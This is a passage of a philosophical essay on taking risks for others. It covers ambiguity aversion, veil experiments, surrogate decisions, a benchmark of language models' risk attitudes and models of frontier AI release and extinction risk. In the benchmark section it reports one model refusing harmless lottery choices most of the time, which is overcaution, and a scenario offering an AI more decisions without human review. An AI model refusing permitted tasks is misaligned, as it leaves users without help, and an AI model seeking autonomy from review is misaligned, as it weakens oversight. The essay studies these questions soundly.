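So far Ruth has lacked either the odds or knowledge of Tom's attitude. Stefánsson combines the two kinds of ignorance behind the veil. His parties know more than Rawls's, who have no probabilities, and less than Harsanyi's, who have equal chances. They consider several sets of chances possible and have some degree of belief in each, but need not be confident in any one of them.

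In his example, one arrangement gives a party a known one-half chance of an excellent life and a one-half chance of a life barely worth living. Another makes one of these lives certain, but she has no idea which and considers them equally likely. A party who dislikes ambiguity prefers the first.

Stefánsson argues that the parties must be as averse to ambiguity as a reasonable person could be. He counts ambiguity aversion as a form of risk aversion, so he thinks the Risk Principle covers it too, and many apparently reasonable people refuse options because the odds are unknown.

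The resulting view of distribution differs from Buchak's, whose theory cannot represent ambiguity aversion. Stefánsson calls it distribution-sensitive utilitarianism. The value of a society is

(share of group 1) × (utility of belonging to group 1 in this society) + … + (share of group n) × (utility of belonging to group n in this society)

The words "in this society" distinguish the formula from ordinary average utility. A comfortable life adds less to the total if half the population is poor than if everyone is comfortable, so the view is egalitarian.

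Utilitarians reject this because they think the chances no longer matter once we know how things turned out. On their view, if a patient dies of kidney failure, it makes no difference whether he had the same chance as others of getting the hospital's only kidney. Stefánsson proves that someone who accepts this view, along with two fairly standard assumptions, cannot be averse to ambiguity. He adds that a committed utilitarian could take the proof as a reason to deny that the parties are averse to ambiguity.

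Suppose Ruth knows that Tom is neutral about known odds but doesn't know how he feels about unknown ones. The lawyers put his chance of winning somewhere between 30 and 70 percent, with a best estimate of one half. If he dislikes ambiguity enough to follow Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, the trial is worth 3 to him, and if he doesn't mind ambiguity, it is worth 5. By Stefánsson's extension of the Risk Principle, Ruth settles. She would go to court if she learned that Tom doesn't mind unknown odds, or if the lawyers established that his chance was exactly one half. Her reason for settling therefore depends on both her ignorance of Tom's attitude and the uncertainty about his chance of winning.

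It is unclear whether one attitude can be the most cautious about both risk and ambiguity. In Stefánsson's model, a person who is 50 percent confident that the trick coin has two heads values a bet on it at half the utility of the prize. If she prefers to bet on the fair coin, she must value a known one-half chance at more than half that utility. Someone with a risk function of p² values it at only a quarter, so in this model she would prefer the trick coin. Stefánsson can still represent a person who hates to give up a guarantee, as in the Allais choices, by letting the value of a chance rise steeply just before certainty. But "be as cautious as is reasonable" may then be two instructions, about risk and about ambiguity, that can conflict.

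His argument also depends on ambiguity aversion being reasonable. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, argue that ambiguity aversion makes people exploitable. A money pump is a series of choices in which someone gives up, for no gain, something she could have kept. To apply their argument to the two coins, suppose that a person would rather bet on the fair coin than on the trick coin, whether she is betting on heads or on tails. She is about to hear whether the coins have landed the same way up.

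If the coins have landed the same way, the two bets on heads win or lose together, and so do the two bets on tails, so she no longer has a reason to prefer the fair coin. If they have landed differently, a bet on heads with the fair coin wins exactly when a bet on tails with the trick coin wins. So if she then prefers the fair coin for heads, she must prefer the trick coin for tails. For at least one of heads and tails, then, she prefers the fair coin before the news but knows that she won't prefer it afterward, whatever the news is. Elga and Gustafsson argue that anyone in this position is open to a money pump.

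The argument is hard to dismiss because it does not assume the sure-thing principle, which most defenders of ambiguity aversion reject. It mainly assumes that the person can rank all her options consistently and that she ignores states she has ruled out. It also applies to someone who bets this way because her evidence supports no single probability, not just to someone who dislikes unknown odds.

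But Ruth has one decision to make tonight and expects no news before she makes it. Stefánsson can also reply that an attitude may be reasonable without being coherent. Whether that reply is enough depends on what Tom could complain about. If Elga and Gustafsson are right that disliking unknown odds is a mistake, it is less clear that Ruth must protect Tom from those odds in case he dislikes them.

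### Losses that nobody would risk

Suppose Tom would lose his home if he lost in court, so that losing has a utility of −100 instead of 0. At even odds, the trial is now worth −45 to him if he is risk-neutral, −72.5 if his risk function is p², and about −22 if it is the bold function √p. Ruth should settle in every case, so learning Tom's attitude would make no difference. A bolder brother should settle too.

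The odds still matter. The table shows how low the chance of losing must be for the trial to be better than the settlement.

| Tom's risk function | Losing has a utility of 0 | Losing has a utility of −100 |
|---|---|---|
| r(p) = √p | 88 percent | 11 percent |
| r(p) = p | 65 percent | 6 percent |
| r(p) = p² | 41 percent | 3 percent |

If losing in court would merely leave Tom with nothing, his attitude to risk determines whether he settles when his chance of losing is between 41 and 88 percent. If losing would cost him his home, his attitude matters only when that chance is between 3 and 11 percent. Above 11 percent even a bold man would settle, and below 3 percent even a cautious one would go to court. A terrible outcome therefore makes both Ruth's and Tom's attitudes less important, but the probabilities still matter unless no gain could justify any risk of that outcome.

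Rawls's conditions for maximin draw a similar contrast between a loss that people could hardly accept and a guaranteed alternative that is good enough. If Tom would lose his home under the settlement too, Ruth would have no safe option, and the argument for settling would disappear. If the settlement lets him keep his home, she can explain her decision without mentioning either's attitude to risk. Tom might still send word that he wants a trial at even odds. Ruth would then have to decide whether to follow an attitude to risk that seems unreasonable, and Buchak does not say whether she should.

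## Experiments on choices behind a veil and for others

Changing one feature of Ruth's decision at a time helps to identify her reason for settling, and experimenters can make similar changes with real people. They can ask people to choose before they know which position they will occupy, or to make the same choice for themselves and for somebody else. Several arguments about caution rely on claims about people, such as that most of them avoid risk, and experiments can test those claims. The results cannot show how anyone should choose. Even if every subject gambled with strangers' money, a stranger who lost could still reasonably complain.

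### Choices behind a laboratory veil

The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer began the best-known veil experiments in the 1980s. Small groups of students learned several principles for distributing income, including the difference principle, and tried to agree on one. The experimenters then assigned each student to an income class at random and paid her accordingly. Most groups chose to maximise average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum, and hardly any chose the difference principle.

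Their choice resembles restricted utility, a rival principle against which Rawls thought maximin gave little help. The result does not undermine his case for the basic liberties, because students in the lowest class only went home with less money, and a laboratory cannot put their freedom of religion at risk. The students also knew how they felt about risk, and each was choosing partly for herself. Experiments with this kind of veil can therefore test caution that comes from a person's own attitude to risk, but not caution on behalf of someone whose attitude is unknown.

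Behind such a veil, inequality becomes a risk for the chooser, as it does for Harsanyi's parties. Kariv and Zame (2008) prove in *Piercing the Veil of Ignorance* that if she cares only about her own income, she will choose a society exactly as she would choose a gamble for herself. Otherwise, her choice also depends on how she ranks distributions when she knows who will get what.

The proof converts each distribution into a "selfish equivalent", the income a person would consider equally good if everyone else got nothing. Suppose that, in choices without risk, she values a distribution at her own income plus the lower of the two incomes. One society gives 12 to one person and 4 to another, while a second gives both 7.

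| Distribution | Selfish equivalent |
|---|---|
| 12 for her, 4 for the other person | 16 |
| 4 for her, 12 for the other person | 8 |
| 7 for each | 14 |

If she is risk-neutral, she values the unequal society at 12 behind the veil and the equal one at 14, so she chooses equality. But if only her own income were at stake, she would take an even chance of 12 or 4 over a certain 7. An experimenter who saw only her choice behind the veil and assumed she was selfish would wrongly conclude she was risk-averse.

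The proof requires that she is not too spiteful or too altruistic. She must like every distribution at least as much as nobody having anything, and for every distribution there must be some income for her alone that she likes at least as much. The proof also requires that a lottery never gets worse in her view when one possible result is replaced with another she likes at least as much. So if two patients need a hospital's only kidney and she thinks it equally good for either to get it, she cannot prefer to toss a coin between them.

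Kariv and Zame read Harsanyi and Rawls as both holding that rationality restricts what a person may choose behind the veil, while her attitudes to risk and to other people's incomes are matters of taste. They conclude from their theorem that if those tastes determine her choice behind the veil, either the choice is also a matter of taste or rationality restricts the tastes too. The argument applies most directly to Harsanyi, whose assumption of equal chances fits their model exactly. Rawls's parties know neither their tastes nor their chances, so they cannot derive a choice from them.

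To find out whether people's choices behind a veil reflect more than risk aversion, an experimenter has to compare them with choices about the same gamble when nobody else is affected. The economist Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch published such an experiment in 2010. Both men and women responded to the risk that the veil created, but only the women showed more concern for equality than the risk could explain. So a person who cares about equality may choose as maximin recommends with only moderate risk aversion. Economists who thought that such a choice must reveal infinite risk aversion overlooked this possibility.

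### Concern for the worst off without a veil

People also pay attention to the worst position when they have no stake in the result. *Economics of the community mechanism* describes an experiment by Tatsuya Kameda and colleagues in which participants distributed payoffs to three other people and, in a separate task, chose lotteries for themselves. Those who followed maximin when distributing payoffs often chose the lottery with the highest minimum payoff. Those who gave the others the largest total preferred riskier but more profitable lotteries. Even participants who did not follow maximin tended to look at the lowest payoff in both tasks.

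The participants bore no risk in the distribution task, so self-protection cannot explain their caution there. Yet it resembled their caution with their own money. Temperament may influence decisions that people would justify by concern for others. Kameda and colleagues suggest instead that both kinds of choice depend on imagining how one would feel in a different position. A brain region associated with taking another's perspective was active when participants attended to the lowest payoff. This fits that suggestion but does not rule out temperament, since a cautious person may imagine bad positions more often. Kodani, Saito and colleagues (2021) added a veil task, so that the same person chose for others, for herself, and for a group in which she did not know her own place.

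Other experiments involve no risk. In *Reducing variance or helping the poorest?*, people divided resources among others and rejected the option with the largest total about 73 percent of the time. A model in which they cared about the smallest share fitted their choices better than one in which they disliked variation between the shares. In *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, 68 participants allocated harm, measured in seconds, either to one person or to a group. Choosing the group spread the harm more thinly but increased the total. Participants chose the group on 59 percent of trials, and on average imposed about 68 more seconds of harm to spare one person from bearing most of it.

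Nobody in these tasks was uncertain about the result, so neither risk aversion nor unknown probabilities can explain the choices. A person who favours the worst off behind a veil may be acting on the same moral view. Experimenters who want to use her choice as evidence about risk have to measure that view separately.

### Choices for friends, patients and strangers

People choosing for a friend might apply their own attitude to risk and choose as they would for themselves, or they might defer and choose as they expect the friend would. To compare these possibilities, Stone, Choi and colleagues (2013) divided 270 students into groups in *I can take the risk, but you should be safe*. One group decided for themselves, another predicted what a similar friend would decide, and another decided for the friend. Eight dilemmas were about physical safety, such as whether to keep a seat beside a passenger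 with flu, and four were about romance, such as whether to ask an attractive person to dance. The table gives the share of risky answers.

| | For oneself | Predicted for a friend | Chosen for a friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical safety | 30.5% | 32.4% | 18.0% |
| Romance | 54.9% | 53.1% | 77.2% |

On average, the students expected their friends to take about as many risks as they did themselves. Yet they chose more cautiously for a friend than for themselves when safety was at stake, and less cautiously in romance. About half would have stayed beside the passenger with flu, but only 16 percent would have left a friend there.

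The safety answers could fit Buchak's Risk Principle. A student might guess that her friend would keep the seat but not be confident enough to act on the guess, and so choose the cautious option instead. The romance answers do not fit the principle, because the students took risks for their friends more often than they expected the friends to. Perhaps they thought a missed romance was worse than an awkward evening. The default would then depend on which mistake is worse, as with the vegetarian guest, and would not always be the cautious option.

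Stone and colleagues explain both results by social approval. On their account, people mostly follow their social group's values when deciding for someone else, but consider many other things when deciding for themselves. In a separate survey of 309 students, people approved more of caution in the safety dilemmas and of boldness in the romantic ones. The researchers selected dilemmas with clear social values, so we cannot infer from the percentages how people choose for friends in general.

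Another experiment gave 312 students scenarios about an outbreak of bird flu, a radioactive bomb and hand washing during flu season. Half of the students made decisions, and they chose more cautiously for a friend than for themselves. The other half predicted that a friend would be less cautious than they would be. Mistaken predictions about the friend's choices therefore cannot explain the extra caution, since they would have led students to take more risks for the friend.

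The wider literature shows the same gap between prediction and choice. Polman and Wu (2020), in *Decision making for others involving risk*, reviewed studies that had found shifts in both directions. They conclude, in a passage quoted in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, that people's predictions of what others would choose are "relatively unrelated" to what they choose for them. Thoma observes that unless the permissive view is right, people regularly fail in their obligations when they take risks for others. This counts against the other views, but not strongly, since people neglect many obligations that they really have.

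Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, combined 78 results from 49 studies with 7,576 participants. They included only actual choices, not advice or predictions, and only cases where the recipient had no say. Overall, people took about as much risk for others as for themselves, but this average combines cases where they took more risk for others with cases where they took less.

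| Kind of decision | Choices for others, compared with choices for oneself |
|---|---|
| Personal relationships | Bolder |
| Medicine | More cautious |
| Money, when choosing between gains | Bolder |
| Money, when choosing between losses | More cautious |

Most people avoid risk when they might gain money and seek it when they might lose some. In both cases, choices about other people's money are closer to risk neutral than choices about one's own. A common explanation is that people feel a risk less strongly when somebody else bears it.

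An earlier experiment by the same researchers shows this effect in more detail. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2017), in *Risk Preferences in Surrogate Decision Making*, recruited 110 people in pairs of friends. Each person chose repeatedly between a sure sum and a chance of £100, for herself, her friend and a stranger. The experimenters summarised her caution by a number h in the formula

value = £100 / (1 + hθ)

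where θ is the odds against winning. For an even chance, θ is 1, so the gamble is worth its average of £50 when h is 1 and about £33 when h is 2. The average logarithm of h, which is 0 for a neutral person, was 0.60 for oneself, 0.55 for a friend and 0.36 for a stranger. Ten participants who liked risk for themselves became less bold for strangers, though ten are too few for a reliable comparison.

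Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Decisions for Others Are Less Risk-Averse in the Gain Frame*, also found that people were less risk-averse with gains and less risk-seeking with losses when choosing for strangers than when choosing for themselves. But this pattern can depend on how people learn the odds. In Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), *The impact of information presentation on self-other risk decision-making*, people who learned the odds from experience were more cautious with others' gains than with their own. The difference disappeared when people were given a description of the odds.

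These results count against the view that ordinary people already follow the Risk Principle. The principle implies that choices for strangers should be the most cautious, because we know least about strangers' attitudes to risk, but in Batteux and colleagues' experiment they were the least cautious. Buchak could reply that the stakes were trivial, since participants received about £3 on average, and that a cautious default matters only when someone could be seriously worse off. The medical results support this reply, because people do choose more cautiously for others when health is at stake. But doctors may also be cautious because they fear being sued, in which case their caution is no evidence that they are thinking about what the patient would accept.

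A more direct test would make the same changes as in Ruth's case. The experimenter would first tell the chooser that the recipient is bold. If the chooser stayed cautious, the experimenter would replace her with someone who takes more risks with her own money.

### AI agents that choose for their users

An AI agent, a system that carries out complex tasks with little supervision, also takes risks for other people. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of Nate and Kate, who have the same taste in restaurants and each want an assistant to plan a dinner. Nate would try a fashionable restaurant with about a 50% chance of getting a table, while Kate would book a mediocre one. An assistant that knew only their tastes and the odds could not choose the right restaurant for each of them.

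Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to think of an AI agent that acts for a user. A proxy represents its user, so it should take the risks that she would take. This suits an assistant that writes emails and arranges meetings in her name. An off-the-shelf tool only has to produce good results, so its developer may set its attitude to risk. For example, a saver who always chooses the safest investment will probably retire with much less money, and she may be better off with a tool that doesn't copy her caution. Even a proxy shouldn't take every risk its user would, such as weaving through traffic in a self-driving car.

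An agent cannot copy the risk attitude of a user it knows nothing about. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite experiments by Charles Holt and Susan Laury in which 56 to 81 percent of participants were risk-averse, depending on the condition, while 13 to 29 percent were risk-neutral and 6 to 15 percent were risk-seeking. A risk-neutral default would therefore be too bold for most new users, and the most cautious reasonable default would be too cautious for nearly all of them. An agent that can ask the user needs neither default, though an agent that asked about every small decision would be of little use.

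In separate work on artificial agents as moral proxies, Thoma points out that it is often unclear whom an agent represents. It may act for each user, or for the company or regulator that controls many such agents. Suppose 10,000 users each have the choice between a certain £40 and an independent even chance of £100 or nothing. A user with a risk function of p², who values each pound equally, values the gamble at £25 and so prefers the £40. A company that looks at the total is choosing between a certain £400,000 and almost exactly £500,000, so even a very cautious company would have its agents gamble. About half the users would get nothing. The company cannot justify the gamble to a cautious user by pointing to the total unless she shares in it.

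### Measured risk attitudes of AI models

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured how nine language models choose between a sure amount and an even chance of a larger or smaller one. In one set of tests, the payoffs were abstract tokens, and the researchers varied whether they went to the model itself, to a human or to another AI. They raised the sure amount one token at a time until the model chose it over the gamble. The gamble averaged 10 tokens, but because of the one-token steps, a switching point of about 9.5 counts as risk-neutral. A lower switching point indicates more caution.

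| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |

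Five models (Opus, Gemini, Llama, Kimi and GLM) were reliably more cautious when choosing for a human than for themselves. The other four did not distinguish between recipients. Even the largest shift was moderate. If each token is worth the same, Kimi's choices for a human match a risk function of about p^1.4, whereas someone with a risk function of p² would switch at 5 tokens.

The shift could mean that a model protects people whose attitudes it does not know, but it is simpler to explain as a best guess about their preferences, which is what the deferential view recommends. The prompts asked the models to choose for a human by estimating that person's preferences, so a model that expected people to be somewhat risk-averse would choose cautiously for them even without a cautious default. Mikaelson and colleagues expected more caution for humans partly because people are "often (though not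 always)" more cautious when choosing for others, citing a meta-analysis by Batteux and colleagues. That meta-analysis found no overall difference, so it gives their expectation only weak support.

When the researchers said that each token would bring the human $10, Gemini's switching point for a human fell by a further 0.67 tokens and Sonnet's by 0.25, while GPT-5.6 remained neutral. In gambles over sums of money, GPT-5.6 was neutral when the gamble averaged $10 but gave up about 8 percent of the average for certainty when it averaged $10 million. Sonnet gave up about 10 percent at $10 and 24 percent at $10 million. A user who watched an agent handle small sums could therefore misjudge how it would handle a large one, such as her pension.

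The models differed more in thirteen scenarios that were more realistic. Most stayed close to neutral in most of them, while Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six. In one, a manager of teachers' pensions must choose between a steady return and an even chance of a high or low one. In a sample answer, Opus 5 preferred the steady return. It gave a reason based on other people's attitudes, noting that the teachers "did not consent" to the risk and would bear the consequences. It also gave a reason based on utility, arguing that a shortfall would hurt the teachers more than a surplus would help them. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that a model's explanation may not reveal what produced its choice.

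In another scenario, an AI system could make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take a gamble with an even chance of making 80 or 10 that way. Opus 5 chose the 14, although the gamble averaged 45. It answered that it did not value independent decisions for their own sake. If so, the choice may have had little to do with risk, because a system that does not value more autonomy gives up nothing by refusing the gamble. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not separate a model's attitude to risk from how much it values the payoffs.

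Newer models are mostly closer to risk neutrality than older ones. Among OpenAI's full-size models, the switching point rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. In six of the seven model families tested, the newer model chose the option with the higher average more often than the older one did. Most of the older models also calculated the averages correctly, but details of the scenario more often outweighed the averages in their choices. A model that ignores those details is easier to predict, but it may take the same risks with a user's medicine as with tokens.

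Some of the measurements are also unstable. Opus 5's switching point varied more than those of the other three leading models when Mikaelson and colleagues repeated the same question, although they call it the most stable of the four. It also moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether they presented the offers together or separately, which is more than the difference between its choices for itself and for a human. All the gambles in the study had even odds, so the results don't directly measure how models respond to small chances of disaster. A model may also behave differently when it acts in the world than when it answers a question about a lottery.

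The researchers had to leave Claude Opus 5.5 out of the main comparison because it refused to choose so often. It refused every time when the tokens were for itself and 69 percent of the time when they were for a human. In the autonomy scenario, it refused 89 percent of the time when the prompt described the gamble first but only 1 percent when the prompt described the sure option first, so the order of the options seems to have mattered more than the risk. A refusal lets the user apply her own attitude to risk, which respects her if she is there to decide but does not help someone who, like Tom, cannot be reached in time.

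## What each ground can justify when a frontier model may be released

A company that releases a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability of its time) takes a risk on behalf of far more people than an AI agent does when it books dinner for its user, and many of those people will never use the model. The company might hold back because it dislikes risk, because it doesn't know what risks these people would accept, or because nobody can say how likely a disaster is. An example with invented numbers shows how much caution each reason supports.

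### An invented release

Suppose a developer must either release or withhold a new model. If it releases the model, there is a 95 percent chance that everyone affected has a utility of 10 and a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe with a utility of −100. If it withholds the model, people keep using older models and have a utility of 2 for certain.

The expected utility of release is 9.5 − 5 = 4.5, so a risk-neutral chooser releases the model. With a risk function of p², release is worth −100 + 0.95² × 110 = −0.73, so the chooser withholds the model, as does anyone who follows maximin. A much less cautious chooser would also withhold it, because the threshold is a risk function of about p^1.47.

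Now suppose that withholding is also risky, because a rival may release a dangerous model of its own. Withholding then has a 2 percent chance of −100 and otherwise gives 2. Its expected utility falls to −0.04, and its value to someone with a risk function of p² falls to −2.04. She now prefers release, although she thinks release is more likely to end in catastrophe. Maximin no longer favours either option, because both have the same worst outcome.

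The table shows how low the chance of catastrophe from release must be for each chooser to prefer it.

| Risk function | Withholding is safe | Withholding carries a 2 percent risk |
|---|---|---|
| r(p) = √p | 14.0 percent | 15.7 percent |
| r(p) = p | 7.3 percent | 9.1 percent |
| r(p) = p² | 3.7 percent | 5.6 percent |
| r(p) = p^2.5 | 3.0 percent | 4.9 percent |
| Maximin | never, if any risk remains | no preference, if any risk remains |

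A person with a risk function of p^2.5, close to Buchak's tentative limit of reasonable caution, still narrowly favors withholding the model when release carries a 5 percent risk. So the rival changes the decision of a moderately cautious person but not of a very cautious one.

This comparison assumes that the 5 percent covers every source of catastrophe, including the rival. If the rival would be just as dangerous after the release, the total risk from releasing would be about 6.9 percent. Release would then be worth −4.66 to someone with a risk function of p², and she would withhold the model after all. A rival's model is therefore a reason for release only if release would make the rival less dangerous, for example by helping hospitals and banks repair their security first.

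Attitudes to risk still matter when developers release many models, because later releases can't offset a catastrophe from which nobody recovers. Ten releases, each with an independent 5 percent chance of such a catastrophe, would together carry about a 40 percent chance of at least one. Attitudes to risk may matter less for ordinary faults, which a company can repair before the next release, because the results of many small bets average out.

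### The developer's own stake

A company may be as cautious as it likes with its own money. If its managers dislike risk, they can give up some profit or pay for another year of testing, and they don't need a theory about the public's attitudes to risk to justify this.

But a company may have much less to lose than everyone else. Suppose that the company would lose only 20 in a catastrophe, because it can do no worse than go bankrupt, and that its other outcomes are as before. Release is then worth 8.5 to a risk-neutral company and about 7.1 to one with a risk function of p². The company would withhold the model only if its risk function were more cautious than about p^6. Even very cautious managers might therefore release a model that a risk-neutral member of the public would want withheld.

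Managers may not be careful enough even though they would also die in a catastrophe that killed everyone. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder 2021) considers when to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most of the mental work people do. Binder finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more, because they stand to gain within their own lifetimes and give no weight to the generations who would never be born. He adds that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce the risk of extinction. A technique that makes release somewhat safer could lead a selfish developer to go ahead when it would otherwise have waited.

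A developer's own caution also gives its rivals no reason to be cautious. If five companies could each release an equally dangerous model, and each followed its own attitude to risk, the company most willing to take risks would decide whether such a model was released. The other four could avoid causing a catastrophe by holding back, but their caution would not stop the fifth from causing one.

### Whose utility curve?

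Some economic models estimate how much extinction risk the benefits of AI could justify. Their results depend heavily on a coefficient of risk aversion, which is easy to mistake for the decision-maker's caution.

In the first model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year, but each year of use carries a 1 percent chance of killing everyone. Society should go on using the AI until another year of growth is no longer worth the danger, which happens when

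u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g / δ

Here c is consumption per person, u′(c) is the utility of a little extra consumption, g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 in the United States today, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year. The right side is 10, so society should use the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of consumption. How long that takes depends on γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion.

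| Coefficient γ | Years of use | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57 percent | 4 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27 percent | 2 percent |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead, the right side is only 5, and society should never start, whichever of these coefficients is correct.

The results differ so much because Jones gives death a utility of 0 and adds a constant to the usual formula so that life is better than death. With a coefficient of 2, the average American's current consumption has a utility of 6, and even infinite consumption would raise that only to 7. With a coefficient of 1, utility has no upper limit.

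In a second model, society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it adopts the AI. With a risk aversion coefficient of 2, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9 percent if consumption then grows by 10 percent a year, and only 7.1 percent if consumption immediately becomes infinite. But if the AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100, the 4.9 percent limit rises to 29 percent, because extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra consumption does.

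The coefficient in these models measures how quickly extra consumption loses value to the people who would live with AI, so a developer's own dislike of risk is no reason to raise it. Jones's social planner maximises expected utility. If the planner were also averse to the gamble between extinction and success, and weighted a probability p of success as p², the highest acceptable risk would fall from 4.9 percent to about 2.5 percent, and from 29 percent to about 16 percent. That further caution would need its own justification, such as evidence of what people are willing to risk.

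People with the same utility function and the same coefficient can also disagree about whether to use the AI, because poorer people have more to gain. Jones notes that poor people would be more willing than rich people to gamble for higher living standards. Suppose the yearly risk is 2 percent and the coefficient is 2. An American with average consumption would then not want to use the AI at all. According to the same formula, someone who consumes half as much would want to use it for more than five years, at a total risk of about 10 percent.

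In Jones's models, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is just as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person has the same chance of dying. He acknowledges that many people would disagree and might accept less risk of extinction. If society gives more weight to the distant future, the acceptable risk falls towards zero when AI only makes people richer. When AI also lengthens life, the acceptable risk can rise above 90 percent, because many future generations would live longer.

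Jones leaves out the possibility of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* by adding a decision about whether to pause. In August 2025 he reported an error in his calculations and said that, with the code corrected, some pause was optimal in certain cases.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers AI far more capable than people and counts only the interests of people who are already alive. Without it, they can expect to live for another 40 years on average. If it succeeds, medicine might keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would give them about 1,400 years. A risk x of immediate universal death still increases their life expectancy if

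(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. The first figure below is his, and the others follow from his formulas for choosing between launching now and never launching.

| Assumptions, added one at a time | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 97 percent |
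| Later years count for less, by 3 percent a year | 44 percent |
| Life is twice as good after success | 72 percent |
| Additional years lose value, with γ = 0.26 | 61 percent |

The coefficient of 0.26 comes from health economics research on how people value a longer life. Bostrom's curve measures the value of quality-adjusted years of life, while Jones's measures the value of consumption, so 0.26 is not a less cautious estimate of the quantity Jones sets at 2. Under both models, a large risk is acceptable for much longer lives, but under Jones's, with a coefficient of 2 or more, only a small risk is acceptable for greater wealth. A developer therefore could not use either model to defend a dangerous release that mainly made offices more productive.

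Risk aversion makes only a modest difference when Bostrom lets the developer wait. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year. In the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best delay is 6.7 years without risk aversion and 8.4 years with a risk-aversion coefficient of 0.26, by which time the risk is still about 21 percent. If the risk starts at 20 percent, the same coefficient increases the best delay from zero to 1.1 years. Bostrom thinks safety research may progress fastest just after a powerful system exists, because researchers can then study the system itself. He therefore often finds that a pause of months or a few years at that point is best.

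Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any policy. A reply in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, apparently also by Bostrom, adds that he would not endorse counting only existing people as his overall view. This restriction matters greatly because extinction would also prevent all future lives.

### People who would accept the gamble

Bostrom objects to comparing superintelligence with Russian roulette and prefers the comparison with risky surgery for someone who will die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, so for many people the alternative to a dangerous release is not a safe and decent life.

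Suppose a dying patient's utility would be −90 if the developer withheld the model and 10 if a successful release cured her. Even with a risk function of p², she would accept up to about a 70 percent chance of catastrophe. A healthy person with the same risk function, whose utility would be 2 without the release, would accept at most a 3.7 percent chance. A developer that withheld the model to respect cautious attitudes would not be respecting the patient's attitude.

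Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people should generally want superintelligence sooner than people who are comfortable and secure. A society that gives extra weight to the worse off therefore has a reason to move faster. This is a problem for the view that concern for the worst off always favours caution. Release may be some people's only chance of a decent life, like the gamble that Hecht defends.

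Outsiders can also misjudge what such people want. In a study Bostrom cites, more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Those who might have to decide for them underestimated how much they valued their remaining time. The study is a good reason not to assume that these patients have little interest in living longer, though it doesn't show that they would gamble with everyone's lives.

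The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent. A heart patient who agrees to an operation risks only her own life, while developing superintelligence could endanger people who never agreed to it. The statistician Olle Häggström rejects Bostrom's argument in *Full speed ahead*. He is 58, and he thinks the race towards superintelligence gives the head of one AI company more influence than almost anyone else over whether he lives to 65.

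The dying patient could answer that those who want to wait are also making a decision about her life. That is a serious complaint, and a developer can't dismiss it by calling delay the safe option. But her illness doesn't entitle her to any treatment she chooses regardless of the risk to others, though it does give her a claim to treatment. The best answer to both people may be to find a less dangerous way to help her. Bostrom allows that specialised AI might produce great advances in medicine before anyone fully deploys a general system, and that it would then be more reasonable to wait longer for the general system. A developer that releases a medical tool while withholding the general model would give the patient some of what she wants without exposing Häggström to the general model's risks.

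### What the public would accept

A developer that withholds a model because it doesn't know what risks people would accept has a reason to find out. It could describe the possible outcomes and their chances to a representative sample of the public and ask whether they would want the release. It would have to state the chances, because someone who is neutral about risk may still oppose a release if they think a catastrophe is more likely than the developer does. If that person would accept a 5 percent risk of catastrophe but believes the risk is 20 percent, learning more about their attitude to risk won't settle the disagreement.

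Such a survey would almost certainly find that people disagree. The developer would know much more about the public's attitudes but still have no rule for combining them. Under the strict form of the Risk Principle, even a large majority in favour would not be enough. A public authority could decide on behalf of everyone, as governments do about nuclear power stations, but a survey run by the company that wants to sell the model does not have the same authority.

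Users can consent for themselves when they accept the terms of a service. A programmer may accept that a model will sometimes damage her files, but she cannot accept for a hospital that criminals will use the same model to attack its computers. Non-users may also have much less to gain from the release. Suppose that half of those affected are users and half are non-users, and that if the release went well, each user would have a utility of 17 and each non-user 3. The average is still 10, a catastrophe is still −100 for everyone, and each person would have 2 without the release.

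| Risk function | Value of release to a user | Value of release to a non-user |
|---|---|---|
| r(p) = √p | 14.04 | 0.39 |
| r(p) = p | 11.15 | −2.15 |
| r(p) = p² | 5.59 | −7.04 |

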